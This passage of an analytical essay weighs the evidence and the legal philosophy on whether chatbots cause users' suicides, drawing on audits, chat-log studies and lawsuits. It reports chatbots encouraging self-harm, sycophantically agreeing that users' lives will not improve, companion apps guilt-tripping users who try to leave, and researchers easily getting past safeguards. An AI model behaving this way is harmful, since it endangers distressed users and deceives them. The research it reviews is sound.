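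OpenAI compared counting such conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, 800,000 of the 1.2 million users counted each week would be there by mistake. The system will also miss people who use euphemisms or never mention what they are planning. The real number could therefore be much lower or higher. The figure also cannot show whether chatbots make people suicidal or people who are already suicidal confide in chatbots.

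### What coincidence alone would produce

Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, many of the people who died by suicide would have used one recently, because so many people do. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) gives a worldwide total of more than 700,000 suicides a year. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. If people who die by suicide used it at the same rate as everyone else, roughly 68,000 of them a year, or 1,300 a week, would have used ChatGPT in the last week of their lives.

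This estimate is crude because ChatGPT's users are not spread evenly across countries or ages, and their number has probably grown. People at risk of suicide may also be more likely than others to turn to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. According to a conference session covered in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate*, 48.7% of American adults with mental health conditions had used a language model for psychiatric support in the past year. The table applies each of these shares to 1,000 deaths.

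| If people who die by suicide resemble | Type of use | Share | Expected among 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world population | ChatGPT in the past week | about 10% | about 100 |
| US adults | A chatbot for mental health | 24% | 240 |
| US adults with mental health conditions | A language model for psychiatric support in the past year | 48.7% | 487 |

Roughly 50,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. The 24% figure would mean about 12,000 deaths a year among people who had used a chatbot for their mental health, even if no chatbot had influenced anyone.

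By comparison, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 36 distinct cases of psychiatric harm in 71 news articles. That is far fewer than we would expect by coincidence, so the number of known cases is not evidence that chatbots cause suicide, or that they are safe, because a case usually becomes public only if a family finds the chats and decides to talk about them.

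Someone's use of ChatGPT around the time he died is therefore almost no evidence of why he died. Messages about suicide add little, since a suicidal person who confides in a chatbot will probably do so near the end. The chatbot's replies are better evidence, though a harmful reply can also precede a death by coincidence. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate received a reply that encouraged suicide, that would be 12,000 people a week, and some of them would die for reasons unrelated to the reply. Coincidence is a much weaker explanation when a chatbot urges on a person who is hesitating and he dies soon afterward.

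### Trials of loneliness and dependence

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They first reported some differences between the groups, but found no significant effect of the assigned conditions in a revised analysis. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

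The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so that last result may reflect people chatting more because they were getting lonelier. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

A later trial did include a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This counts against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But three weeks with an assigned companion is very different from the ten and a half months that Sewell Setzer spent with characters he had picked himself.

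The experiment closest to the families' claims is about sycophancy. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This is direct evidence that a chatbot with one of the alleged defects can come to rival friends and family as a source of advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is harmful.

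Longer studies have been unable to use random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Both links were weak. A one standard deviation increase in engagement was associated with a drop of about 0.15 standard deviations in in-person contact, and the link between contact and well-being was similar in size. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact.

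The chatbot may not have caused even that. Zhang and colleagues measured contact and well-being in the same survey, so the unhappiness may have come first, and engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. But a tiny average effect can hide serious effects on a few people. In another survey, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 people for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports their view that easy conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with humans.

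None of these studies could have detected an effect on suicide. At the worldwide rate of about 8.5 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides among 981 people in four weeks is less than 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot raised the risk by half, researchers would need to follow two groups of about 900,000 people each for a year.

### Medical records and real chat logs

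Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. Two of the researchers judged that the notes on 38 of these patients were compatible with harm. The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38 and suicidality or self-harm for six.

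The researchers wrote in their study that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have done without a chatbot. Their university was less careful when it announced that people with mental illness who use chatbots risk getting worse. The six cases also can't be used to calculate a rate, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots and may have missed most cases, and some of the six patients may have become suicidal for other reasons.

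Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

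These seven or so cases are important because they come from real users and show that chatbots can behave as the lawsuits allege. But 9.9% is not an estimate of how often this happens, because many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and a person whose chatbot had answered sensibly would have had little reason to join.

News reports are weaker evidence. Chung and colleagues found that most relied on chat logs or screenshots, and that only one of the 61 accounts with full data included police or medical documentation. Reports from clinicians are also limited. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly bad experiences to the *New York Times*, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). But psychiatrists are more likely to see people who got worse than people who felt better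 after talking to a chatbot and cancelled their appointments.

Individual case reports rarely attribute a patient's condition to the chatbot alone. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for example, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, treats such reports as useful for generating hypotheses but unable to establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

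### How chatbots reply to people in distress

Most research on chatbots and suicide consists of audits, in which researchers send a model messages from an invented user and grade its replies. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers, most of them audits. Chatbots generally did well at empathy and support. They did worst when the risk was moderate or ambiguous, and often took several turns to refer the user to help. Openly harmful replies were rare under normal conditions, but researchers who tried to get around the safeguards easily got bad replies.

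A larger audit from the company Scale AI, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and set out what a good reply should contain. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for calming the situation. When models fully recognised a crisis, they still left out at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time, although they offered no route to human help in only 5.5% of those conversations.

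The failures in these audits are therefore mostly omissions, which are harder to sue over than the harmful replies that the Raines allege.

The lawsuits also involve months of conversation, and audits have only begun to cover long exchanges. In *DistressBench*, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, but nearly all of the longer ones had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often sycophancy. These results show how a model can fail when a tester keeps pushing it to, which is not quite the same as how it behaves with a lonely teenager.

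Peart and colleagues at Oxford tested gradual disclosure more carefully. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread throughout. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standards of experienced support workers in 26–59% of conversations when the hints were in one message, and in 3–6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. None of the hints amounted to a crisis on its own, so a low score means the model missed a chance to help.

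OpenAI has reported much better results. In October 2025 it said that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Both sets of results could be right, because OpenAI's published example of a long-conversation test involves users asking for instructions, and those requests are far easier to recognise than a passing remark about not sleeping. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good reply. Clinicians who graded the same replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

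Other audits have looked at psychosis and medical advice. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a study in which every tested version of ChatGPT gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, failed to direct some high-risk users to a crisis line in tests by Mount Sinai researchers.

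Audits of this kind can help show that a safer design was possible, since some models do much better than others on the same test. They can't show how replies affect real people, because the users are invented. Their results also go out of date quickly. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and a test of a 2026 model is little evidence of how the one he used behaved.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used it had significantly greater reductions in symptoms than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and a chatbot designed for therapy may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. But many people are also waiting for treatment or going without it. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of common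 mental health conditions reported receiving medication or psychological therapy, according to figures cited by Peart and colleagues.

Some users believe a chatbot has protected them. In a late-2025 poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or well-being. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% (about 150 people) said it had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. However, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% (about 67 people) said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

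Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because a "potential crisis" may be much less serious than a suicide attempt, the two groups may overlap, and anyone who died after talking to a chatbot could not answer the poll. But both figures come from people's own accounts of how a chatbot affected them, so there is no good reason to accept the 9% and dismiss the 20%.

The Danish records also include 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) discusses a review that links emotional relationships with chatbots to severe harms but also to short-term reductions in loneliness. The same product may well help most of its distressed users and badly harm a few.

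### How a long conversation could do harm

The lawsuits and the clinical literature propose several ways that months of chat could contribute to a suicide. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a gradual process in which some users sleep less, withdraw from people and narrow their attention to the chatbot, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. Researchers have measured only parts of this process.

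One proposed pathway is that a chatbot validates a person's hopelessness. A study of 11 models, cited by Peart and colleagues, found that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. But validation can be good for a suicidal person. Moore and colleagues note that it can help to acknowledge and discuss the feelings behind suicidal thoughts. The danger would come if a chatbot went from accepting that someone is in pain to agreeing that nothing will improve. No experiment described in these papers tests whether that kind of agreement makes a person more suicidal.

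The Character.AI survey gives some support for a link between chatbot use and withdrawal from other people, but it is hard to tell whether the withdrawal is a cause or an effect. In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, four law scholars argue that suicide has many causes and that technology often reflects distress rather than producing it. They list other warning signs in Sewell Setzer's life, including anxiety, depression, lost sleep and withdrawal from teachers and peers. These may be rival explanations for his death. But his mother alleges that he became withdrawn after he started using the app, and if she is right, his withdrawal is part of how the app harmed him.

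Evidence on dependence is somewhat better, though the claim that dependence leads to suicide remains an allegation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which emotionally manipulated users who tried to say goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics significantly increased engagement. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, though this may be because people who were already absorbed sent and received more such messages.

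In audits, models have sometimes given information about suicide methods, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave it to Adam. No one knows how often users act on such information or would have found it elsewhere.

A chatbot could also let people keep a crisis hidden. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told her mother, or she might still have told no one. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, people who believed that a screening interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves. But nobody has measured whether people who tell a chatbot then feel less need to tell a human.

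### How long suicidal crises last

OpenAI's data suggest that most people who write about suicide to ChatGPT survive the year. This makes it harder for defendants to argue, as a general claim, that a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts would have died anyway. Even if the same 1.2 million people appeared in OpenAI's estimate every week of the year and accounted for all of the roughly 68,000 suicides expected among ChatGPT's users, about 94% of them would survive the year. If two thirds of them were false alarms, about 83% of the rest would survive. The real survival rate is probably higher, because new people join the group each week and some of those who die never write about suicide to a chatbot.

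Suicidal thoughts can last for years, but the move from thought to action is often fast. Holley and colleagues write that this rapid progression often leaves no opportunity to intervene. Both sides of the dispute over responsibility can use this point. If the dangerous period is short, a chatbot's replies during it could determine whether the person lives, either by encouraging him to act or by keeping him talking until the danger passes. But a short crisis also leaves a company little time to notice and respond, and it makes replies from months earlier less likely to have been decisive.

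Even trained people find it hard to recognise these periods. A study cited by Peart and colleagues looked at 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Some of those judgements may have been right at the time, since risk can change quickly.

Ambivalence also suggests that a suicide was not inevitable. A person who wants to die but also wants someone to stop him is undecided, and a small influence may determine what he does. If the Raines' account is accurate, Adam was ambivalent when he considered leaving a sign for his family to find. Experts convened by the American Association of Suicidology advise getting immediate help when someone threatens suicide or looks for a way to do it, which would make little sense if people at that point could no longer be helped.

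### General causation

These studies don't give a relative risk of suicide for chatbot users, so an expert witness can't use them to calculate the probability of causation. An August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and identified 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers considered it unclear how often sycophancy occurs or how much it affects users.

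It is easier to support general causation in the ordinary sense, which means only that a chatbot can contribute to a suicide. Chatbots sometimes encourage people who say they want to hurt themselves, and people come to rely on sycophantic assistants for personal advice. Most suicidal people do not die by suicide, so their deaths are not inevitable. It would be surprising if, among millions of such conversations, a chatbot's encouragement had never led to a suicide that would not otherwise have happened. But this is an inference from several separate findings, and a judge who wants epidemiological proof may not accept it. It could be true even if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

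The families need evidence about particular defects, and OpenAI is probably the best source. The company estimated that its 2025 changes cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If those replies were causing deaths, the changes should have prevented some of them. Tens of thousands of suicides a year are expected among ChatGPT's users, so researchers could in principle detect a change of a few per cent, but they would have to match accounts to death records and allow for everything else that changed in the same months. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers.

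## When a person's own choice breaks the chain of causation

Suppose a family can prove that their son would have lived if a chatbot had not encouraged him to die. The company can still argue that he made the decision himself. On this argument, the chatbot was a factual cause of his death, but his choice was a superseding cause, which would relieve the company of liability. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how free a choice must be to have this effect, and some think even a completely free choice should not.

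Two invented users, a man of 35 and a boy of 14, make their views easier to compare. Both are lonely, but neither has seriously considered suicide. Each talks to the same chatbot every day for six months. It agrees with nearly everything they write, including that their lives will not get better, and when they begin to write about suicide, it encourages them. Both die by suicide, and neither would have done so without the chatbot. For simplicity, this example assumes that the company must answer for the chatbot's replies as if an employee had typed them.

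### Hart and Honoré on free choices

The best-known account of how a choice can displace earlier causes is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They asked how people pick out the cause of an event from its many factual causes. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs both his match and oxygen, but nobody would call the oxygen the cause. As Lipton (1992) summarizes their answer in *Causation Outside the Law*, a factual cause counts as "the cause" only if it is a voluntary human act or something abnormal, and no later act or abnormal event displaces it. What seems abnormal depends on who is asking. A farmer may blame a famine on drought, while a food agency blames the government for failing to store grain. Similarly, a psychiatrist might name depression as the cause of a suicide and a software engineer might name a missing safeguard,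 without disagreeing about what happened.

Hart and Honoré gave the example of a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and just as the flames are dying out, B deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré concluded that B caused the forest fire and A did not, although A would have caused it if a breeze had revived the flames. A later act displaces an earlier one as the cause in this way only if it is free, deliberate and informed. But according to *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018), they thought that such an act could displace the earlier one even when it was natural and probable. On this view, a company would not become the cause of a suicide merely because it should have expected some users to die.

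In the forest, A does nothing to influence B, whereas the chatbot urges its users on. Hart and Honoré treated giving someone a reason to act as different from causing the act. Honoré later wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we naturally say one person caused another to act when they coerced or deceived them, but not when they advised or encouraged them. He added that people usually decide for several reasons, and that often we know only that the reasons were enough when taken together. On this view, the company gave the man of 35 a reason to die and he acted on it. The law might still hold the company responsible, as it sometimes does with people who encourage harm, but not because the company caused his death in the ordinary sense.

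Honoré defended limits of this kind by appealing to personal identity. A student who passes an exam needed help from parents, teachers, a doctor and perhaps a girlfriend, and if they all shared equally in the success, it would no longer be especially the student's. That is a good reason to give the student most of the credit but a weaker reason to give the teacher none, and most people would thank the teacher.

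Lipton thinks Hart and Honoré's account excuses too many people. In one of their examples, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a lad posing as the lift operator invites a man to step in. Under their rule, the lad's trick means that the carelessness no longer counts as a cause of the injury. Lipton says we would blame the lad but might still call the open shaft a cause. He prefers to ask whether a factor made the outcome more likely, and encouragement from a chatbot could pass that test even if the user chose freely. Hart and Honoré also made an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit, so leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York still counts as a cause of its theft.

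### Heroin and the House of Lords

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, adopted the free-choice principle when it quashed Simon Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. Kennedy had prepared heroin for another man, who took it himself and died. According to the law report summary *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the Lords ruled that a supplier in such a case is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was "a fully-informed and responsible adult".

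*Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) quotes the Lords' reasoning in *Kennedy* that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. The Lords recognised exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but nobody in *Kennedy* relied on any of these. The boy of 14 would come within the exception for the young. For the man, someone would have to show that he was vulnerable or that the chatbot had deceived him.

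*Kennedy* also helps a company more if its chatbot gave out information than if the chatbot encouraged a suicide. Kennedy gave the man an opportunity, and nobody suggested that he had talked the man into anything. In another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the legal philosopher John Gardner suggests that a wrongdoer bears more of the risk of what others do when he gives them a reason to do it than when he merely gives them an opportunity.

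*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, criticizes the ruling for treating an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice. It also points out that English courts don't apply the principle consistently. In *Blaue*, the stabbed woman refused treatment after careful thought, but the court still held her attacker responsible for her death.

Simester thinks the rule makes sense in criminal law for reasons largely unrelated to causation. If one person's deliberate choice could turn someone else into a killer, people would be able to make criminals of one another. A criminal conviction also labels a person in a way that an order to pay damages does not. The argument is therefore weaker in tort, which has no such general rule. When a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief walked in, an English court made the decorator pay for the loss, although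 the thief chose freely. The families' suits are civil claims in American courts, so *Kennedy* is much less useful to OpenAI as a precedent than its firm wording suggests.

### Moore's seven conditions

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, has drawn a more detailed test from British and American decisions in tort and criminal law. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven conditions that must all hold for a later human act to relieve an earlier actor of liability. A family suing over a suicide would therefore need to show only that one of them does not hold.

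| Condition for the later act | The man of 35 | The boy of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| It came after the defendant's act | Yes | Yes |
| It contributed significantly to the harm | Yes | Yes |
| It was independent of any motive the defendant supplied | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| The person was highly culpable, usually because he intended the harm | He intended it, but "culpable" seems the wrong word | The same |
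| He controlled his own movements | Yes | Yes |
| No threat, natural necessity or legal duty forced him | Probably | Probably |
| He was a responsible agent | Yes, unless he was seriously ill | Disputable |

The company could easily show that each user's act met the conditions about timing, significance and bodily control. Each user acted after reading the replies, and his act led directly to his death. The condition about bodily control excludes only people who are asleep, unconscious, in shock, under hypnosis or moving by reflex.

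The culpability condition suits cases unlike suicide. Moore gives the example of a man who lights the fuse of a bomb beside a prison wall and leaves. The fuse goes out, a passing stranger relights it for fun, and the explosion kills a guard. The stranger is plainly a wrongdoer, so it seems fair to attribute the death to him instead of the bomber. A suicidal person has not wronged anyone in this way. If the condition requires serious wrongdoing, a suicide could never satisfy it, and the traditional suicide rule was always a mistake. Courts that applied the rule must have thought intention was enough. The boy still intended to die, even if he formed that intention within minutes.

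A sailor who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm acts from natural necessity. Some suicidal people might say their pain left them as little choice as the storm left the sailor. A court would probably resist the comparison, because most people who feel this way do not die by suicide. But the comparison is hard to dismiss entirely, particularly if the chatbot had agreed for months that the user had no other way out.

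Moore's condition about responsible agents excludes the very young, the insane and the very drunk. A boy of 14 is not very young in this sense, and courts convict teenagers of crimes. In civil law, though, a teenager's wrongdoing may not relieve an adult of responsibility. Gardner discusses the *Dorset Yacht* case, in which young offenders damaged yachts while in the custody of a government department. He explains that a court may well decide that such conduct does not break the chain, because it is rather predictable. So the boy could be responsible enough to be punished for vandalism but not independent enough for his choice to relieve a company of responsibility.

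### Whose motive was it?

In the chatbot cases, a company would have the most trouble meeting Moore's condition that the person acted independently of any motive the company supplied. The man in *Kennedy* had his own reasons for taking heroin. Similarly, a chatbot that only answered a question about methods would have supplied a means without a motive, although answering may be dangerous enough to make the company liable on other grounds.

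A chatbot can supply a motive in more than one way. It might give the man a new reason to die by falsely persuading him that nobody cares about him. It might strengthen a reason he already has by agreeing that it is a good one, or weaken his reasons for living by drawing him away from his friends. The relationship itself may also become a motive. Sewell Setzer, who felt he had fallen in love with a character, died five days after his parents took his phone away. If losing the character was part of why he died, the product supplied some of his motive, whether or not its last reply encouraged him.

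A company would say that the chatbot supplies a motive only when it falsely claims that nobody cares, because agreement merely endorses a motive the user already had and loneliness isn't a motive for anything in particular. But motives differ in strength as well as content. A passing thought that life is pointless is not yet a motive for suicide, and if months of agreement turned it into one, the user did not have that motive independently of the chatbot. This seems the better view of the invented pair, who had never seriously considered suicide. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, so his motive is much harder to attribute to it. Mathias Habib's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems. If that is true, his case is closer to the invented ones.

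Sycophancy makes the origin of a motive especially hard to trace. Because the chatbot's replies follow the user's own ideas, a company may be able to show from the log that the user was the first to express every dark thought in it. But a user who hears his own idea repeated by an apparently independent adviser gains confirmation he did not have before. If a human friend had agreed with him every day for six months that his life would never improve, we would not conclude that the friend had no influence because the user had said it first.

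The same six months probably shaped the boy's motives more than the man's, because the boy had fewer settled beliefs about what his life was worth and six months is a much larger part of his life. A court therefore has a reason to treat the two differently even if it considers both responsible agents.

### Can someone cause another person's free choice?

Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, gave the strongest defence of personal autonomy. In a 1989 article, he called the individual's will the "prime cause" of his behaviour. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that he meant this as a claim about responsibility, not science. He thought responsibility should rest with the last person to choose freely, but he accepted that researchers can study the causes of human behaviour and that judges can consider those causes in sentencing.

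Williams's conditions for a free choice are stricter than his slogan suggests. The later actor must be of responsible age and sound mind, know fully what he is doing, and not be acting under "pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct". The boy's family could argue that he was too young, and the man's family that his despair was stress resulting from the chatbot's replies. Even a firm defender of autonomy could therefore side with both families, provided the chatbot made the users' distress worse.

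The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act. He compared influencing a person to pulling a trigger. In his view, if a trivial remark is enough to make someone act, his own character explains most of the act. But if it takes an extremely strong stimulus to make him do something he would otherwise have resisted, the act belongs both to him and to the person who supplied the stimulus.

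*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to *Wallace*, an English case about an acid attack. The attacker left her former lover permanently disabled and in constant pain. He chose to go on living while he had hope of improving, but once doctors ruled this out, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful. His doctors found him of sound mind and granted his request. His decision was about as deliberate and informed as a decision can be, yet the attack clearly explains it, and the article concludes that the attacker caused his death. The Court of Appeal had told the trial judge to ask jurors whether a suicide had been reasonably foreseeable, and the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

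Text on a screen is a far weaker stimulus than those injuries, and most users would presumably ignore it or close the app. By that standard, the man and the boy were mainly responsible, causally, for their own deaths. But Feinberg also held that the more expectable a reaction is, the less it breaks the causal connection. A reaction can be expectable because people generally behave that way, or because the first actor knows something particular about this person. A user's vulnerability therefore has two opposite effects. It means a weaker stimulus can provoke him, which suggests that the act was his own, but it also makes his death more expectable, which strengthens the causal connection to the company.

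Much then depends on what the company knew. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that someone who consciously exploits another person's weakness can't excuse himself by pointing out how easily the exploitation worked. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, as his parents' lawyers allege, the company had special information about him, but a flag in a database doesn't mean that anyone consciously exploited him.

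Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, would describe the chatbot's encouragement as complicity. He held that we don't cause the free acts of responsible people when we influence them, so the law needs separate rules for accomplices. Someone who persuades a friend to rob a bank is guilty because he took part in the friend's crime.

Complicity fits the bank robber better than either of the invented users. An accomplice takes part in someone else's wrong, and suicide is not a crime in the states where the families are suing. An accomplice must also have a guilty state of mind, which would be hard to find in a company that never knew what its chatbot had written. According to Gardner, tort law doesn't distinguish accomplices from principals. If Kadish is right about causation, the man's family could have no claim based on either causation or complicity, unless a statute specifically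 covers encouraging suicide. Gardner thinks an accomplice does contribute causally to the result, but indirectly, through what the principal does. On his view, a civil court could count encouragement as a cause and still accept that the man made a choice.

Moore himself doubts that the free-choice doctrine has any basis in how causation works. As Simester explains Moore's argument, people choose for reasons, and reasons are causes, so a decision is an effect of earlier events as well as a cause of later ones and can't be a literal fresh start. Moore thinks causation comes in degrees and fades over a long chain, so in both invented cases he would ask how much the replies contributed. The user's age would matter only if it changed how much influence the replies had.

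Simester agrees that choices have causes, but asks whether the defendant caused this choice. He imagines dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides into two channels. He influences where the ball starts, but so many other forces act on it that he does not determine which channel it enters. He compares a mature person's mind to the stream, because a single remark is soon lost among many other influences. A threat can be different, because fear may dominate every other motive, just as an engine could drive the ball despite the current.

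His comparison works well for one bad reply but less well for months of conversation, because someone who walks beside the stream and nudges the ball every few metres has a good deal of control over where it goes. Adam Raine was allegedly having hundreds of chats a day by the end. But repetition alone would not show that the replies all pushed him in the same direction. OpenAI says that many of them pointed him towards help, and its defence is stronger if the effects of the replies mostly cancelled out.

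### What makes a choice less free

Most of these writers accept that freedom comes in degrees. Simester observes that nobody is perfectly autonomous, since most of us reach adulthood with values we did not choose. People only have to be autonomous enough for their choices to count as free. A court may still have to decide whether a choice broke the chain of causation, but people whose choices count as free may not all be equally free.

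Mental disorder can reduce freedom without removing it. A depressed man may manage his job and money sensibly but be unable to imagine ever feeling better. His decision to die then depends on a belief that his illness produced. Evidence of such an illness may help the company argue that he would have died anyway, but it also suggests that his choice was less free, which weakens the argument that his choice relieves the company of responsibility. OpenAI can't easily cite Adam's years of suicidal thoughts to show that he was already ill and also describe his death as the free choice of an independent person.

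Deception seems simpler, because a choice based on a lie is not fully informed. Gardner notes that criminal courts treat someone whom the defendant has deceived, drugged or hypnotised as an "innocent agent", so the defendant is directly responsible for what that person does. But the man of 35 knew that he would die. If the chatbot had convinced him that nobody cared about him, he would have been misinformed about his reasons for the act, not about the act itself. Courts will hesitate to call every such choice unfree, because people often make important decisions based on false beliefs, but they have less reason to hesitate when the company's own product supplied the belief.

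The complaint in *Garcia* alleged that one of the characters presented itself as a licensed therapist. A user who believed this might trust its replies more than they deserved. The family would still need to show that the user who died believed the claim and that it affected his decision.

Manipulation can undermine a choice without any single important lie. *Novus Actus and Beyond* also discusses *Field*, an English case in which a man pretended to love his victim, who made him a beneficiary of his will. For months the man secretly drugged the victim to confuse him, hoping that the victim would doubt his own sanity and die by suicide. When this failed, he encouraged the victim to drink heavily, and the victim died. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the victim did not know that the drinks were meant to kill him and so had not made an informed decision.

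The article argues that this reasoning is strained because the victim knew what he was drinking. A better explanation, it argues, is that months of manipulation had given him reasons to seek escape in alcohol, so the drinking was less his own doing than it would otherwise have been. This explanation is closer than *Kennedy* to the chatbot families' allegations because it treats a voluntary act as the product of a long relationship. The major difference is that the man in *Field* wanted his victim to die.

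Emotional dependence is harder for the families to use. The Lords in *Kennedy* treated a drug user's choice as free, and a court that took the same view of chatbot users would not be persuaded by evidence that a teenager could not stop using one. The families can answer that the company created the dependence through its design. But dependence on a chatbot explains why someone kept talking to it, and doesn't by itself explain why he wanted to die. A family would have to show that he relied on the chatbot to judge whether his life was worth living, or that he could not bear to lose the chatbot.

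The boy's choice would be less free than the man's, but age does not reduce freedom by a fixed amount. A healthy boy who used the chatbot for a week might choose more freely than a severely depressed man who had talked to nothing else for a year. How freely a person chooses can also change within a day. He may be calm and reflective at noon, desperate at midnight and glad to be alive in the morning, so a court would need to know his state of mind when he acted and what the chatbot was writing then.

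### Manipulation without a manipulator

Intention matters a great deal in *Field*. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the old legal maxim that intended consequences are never too remote. Someone who is trying to bring about a death already has every reason to stop, so it is fair to hold him responsible even if the death happens in a surprising way. No family has to show that OpenAI wanted a customer to die, and it would be absurd to suggest that it did. The company can therefore argue that there was no manipulation because there was no manipulator.

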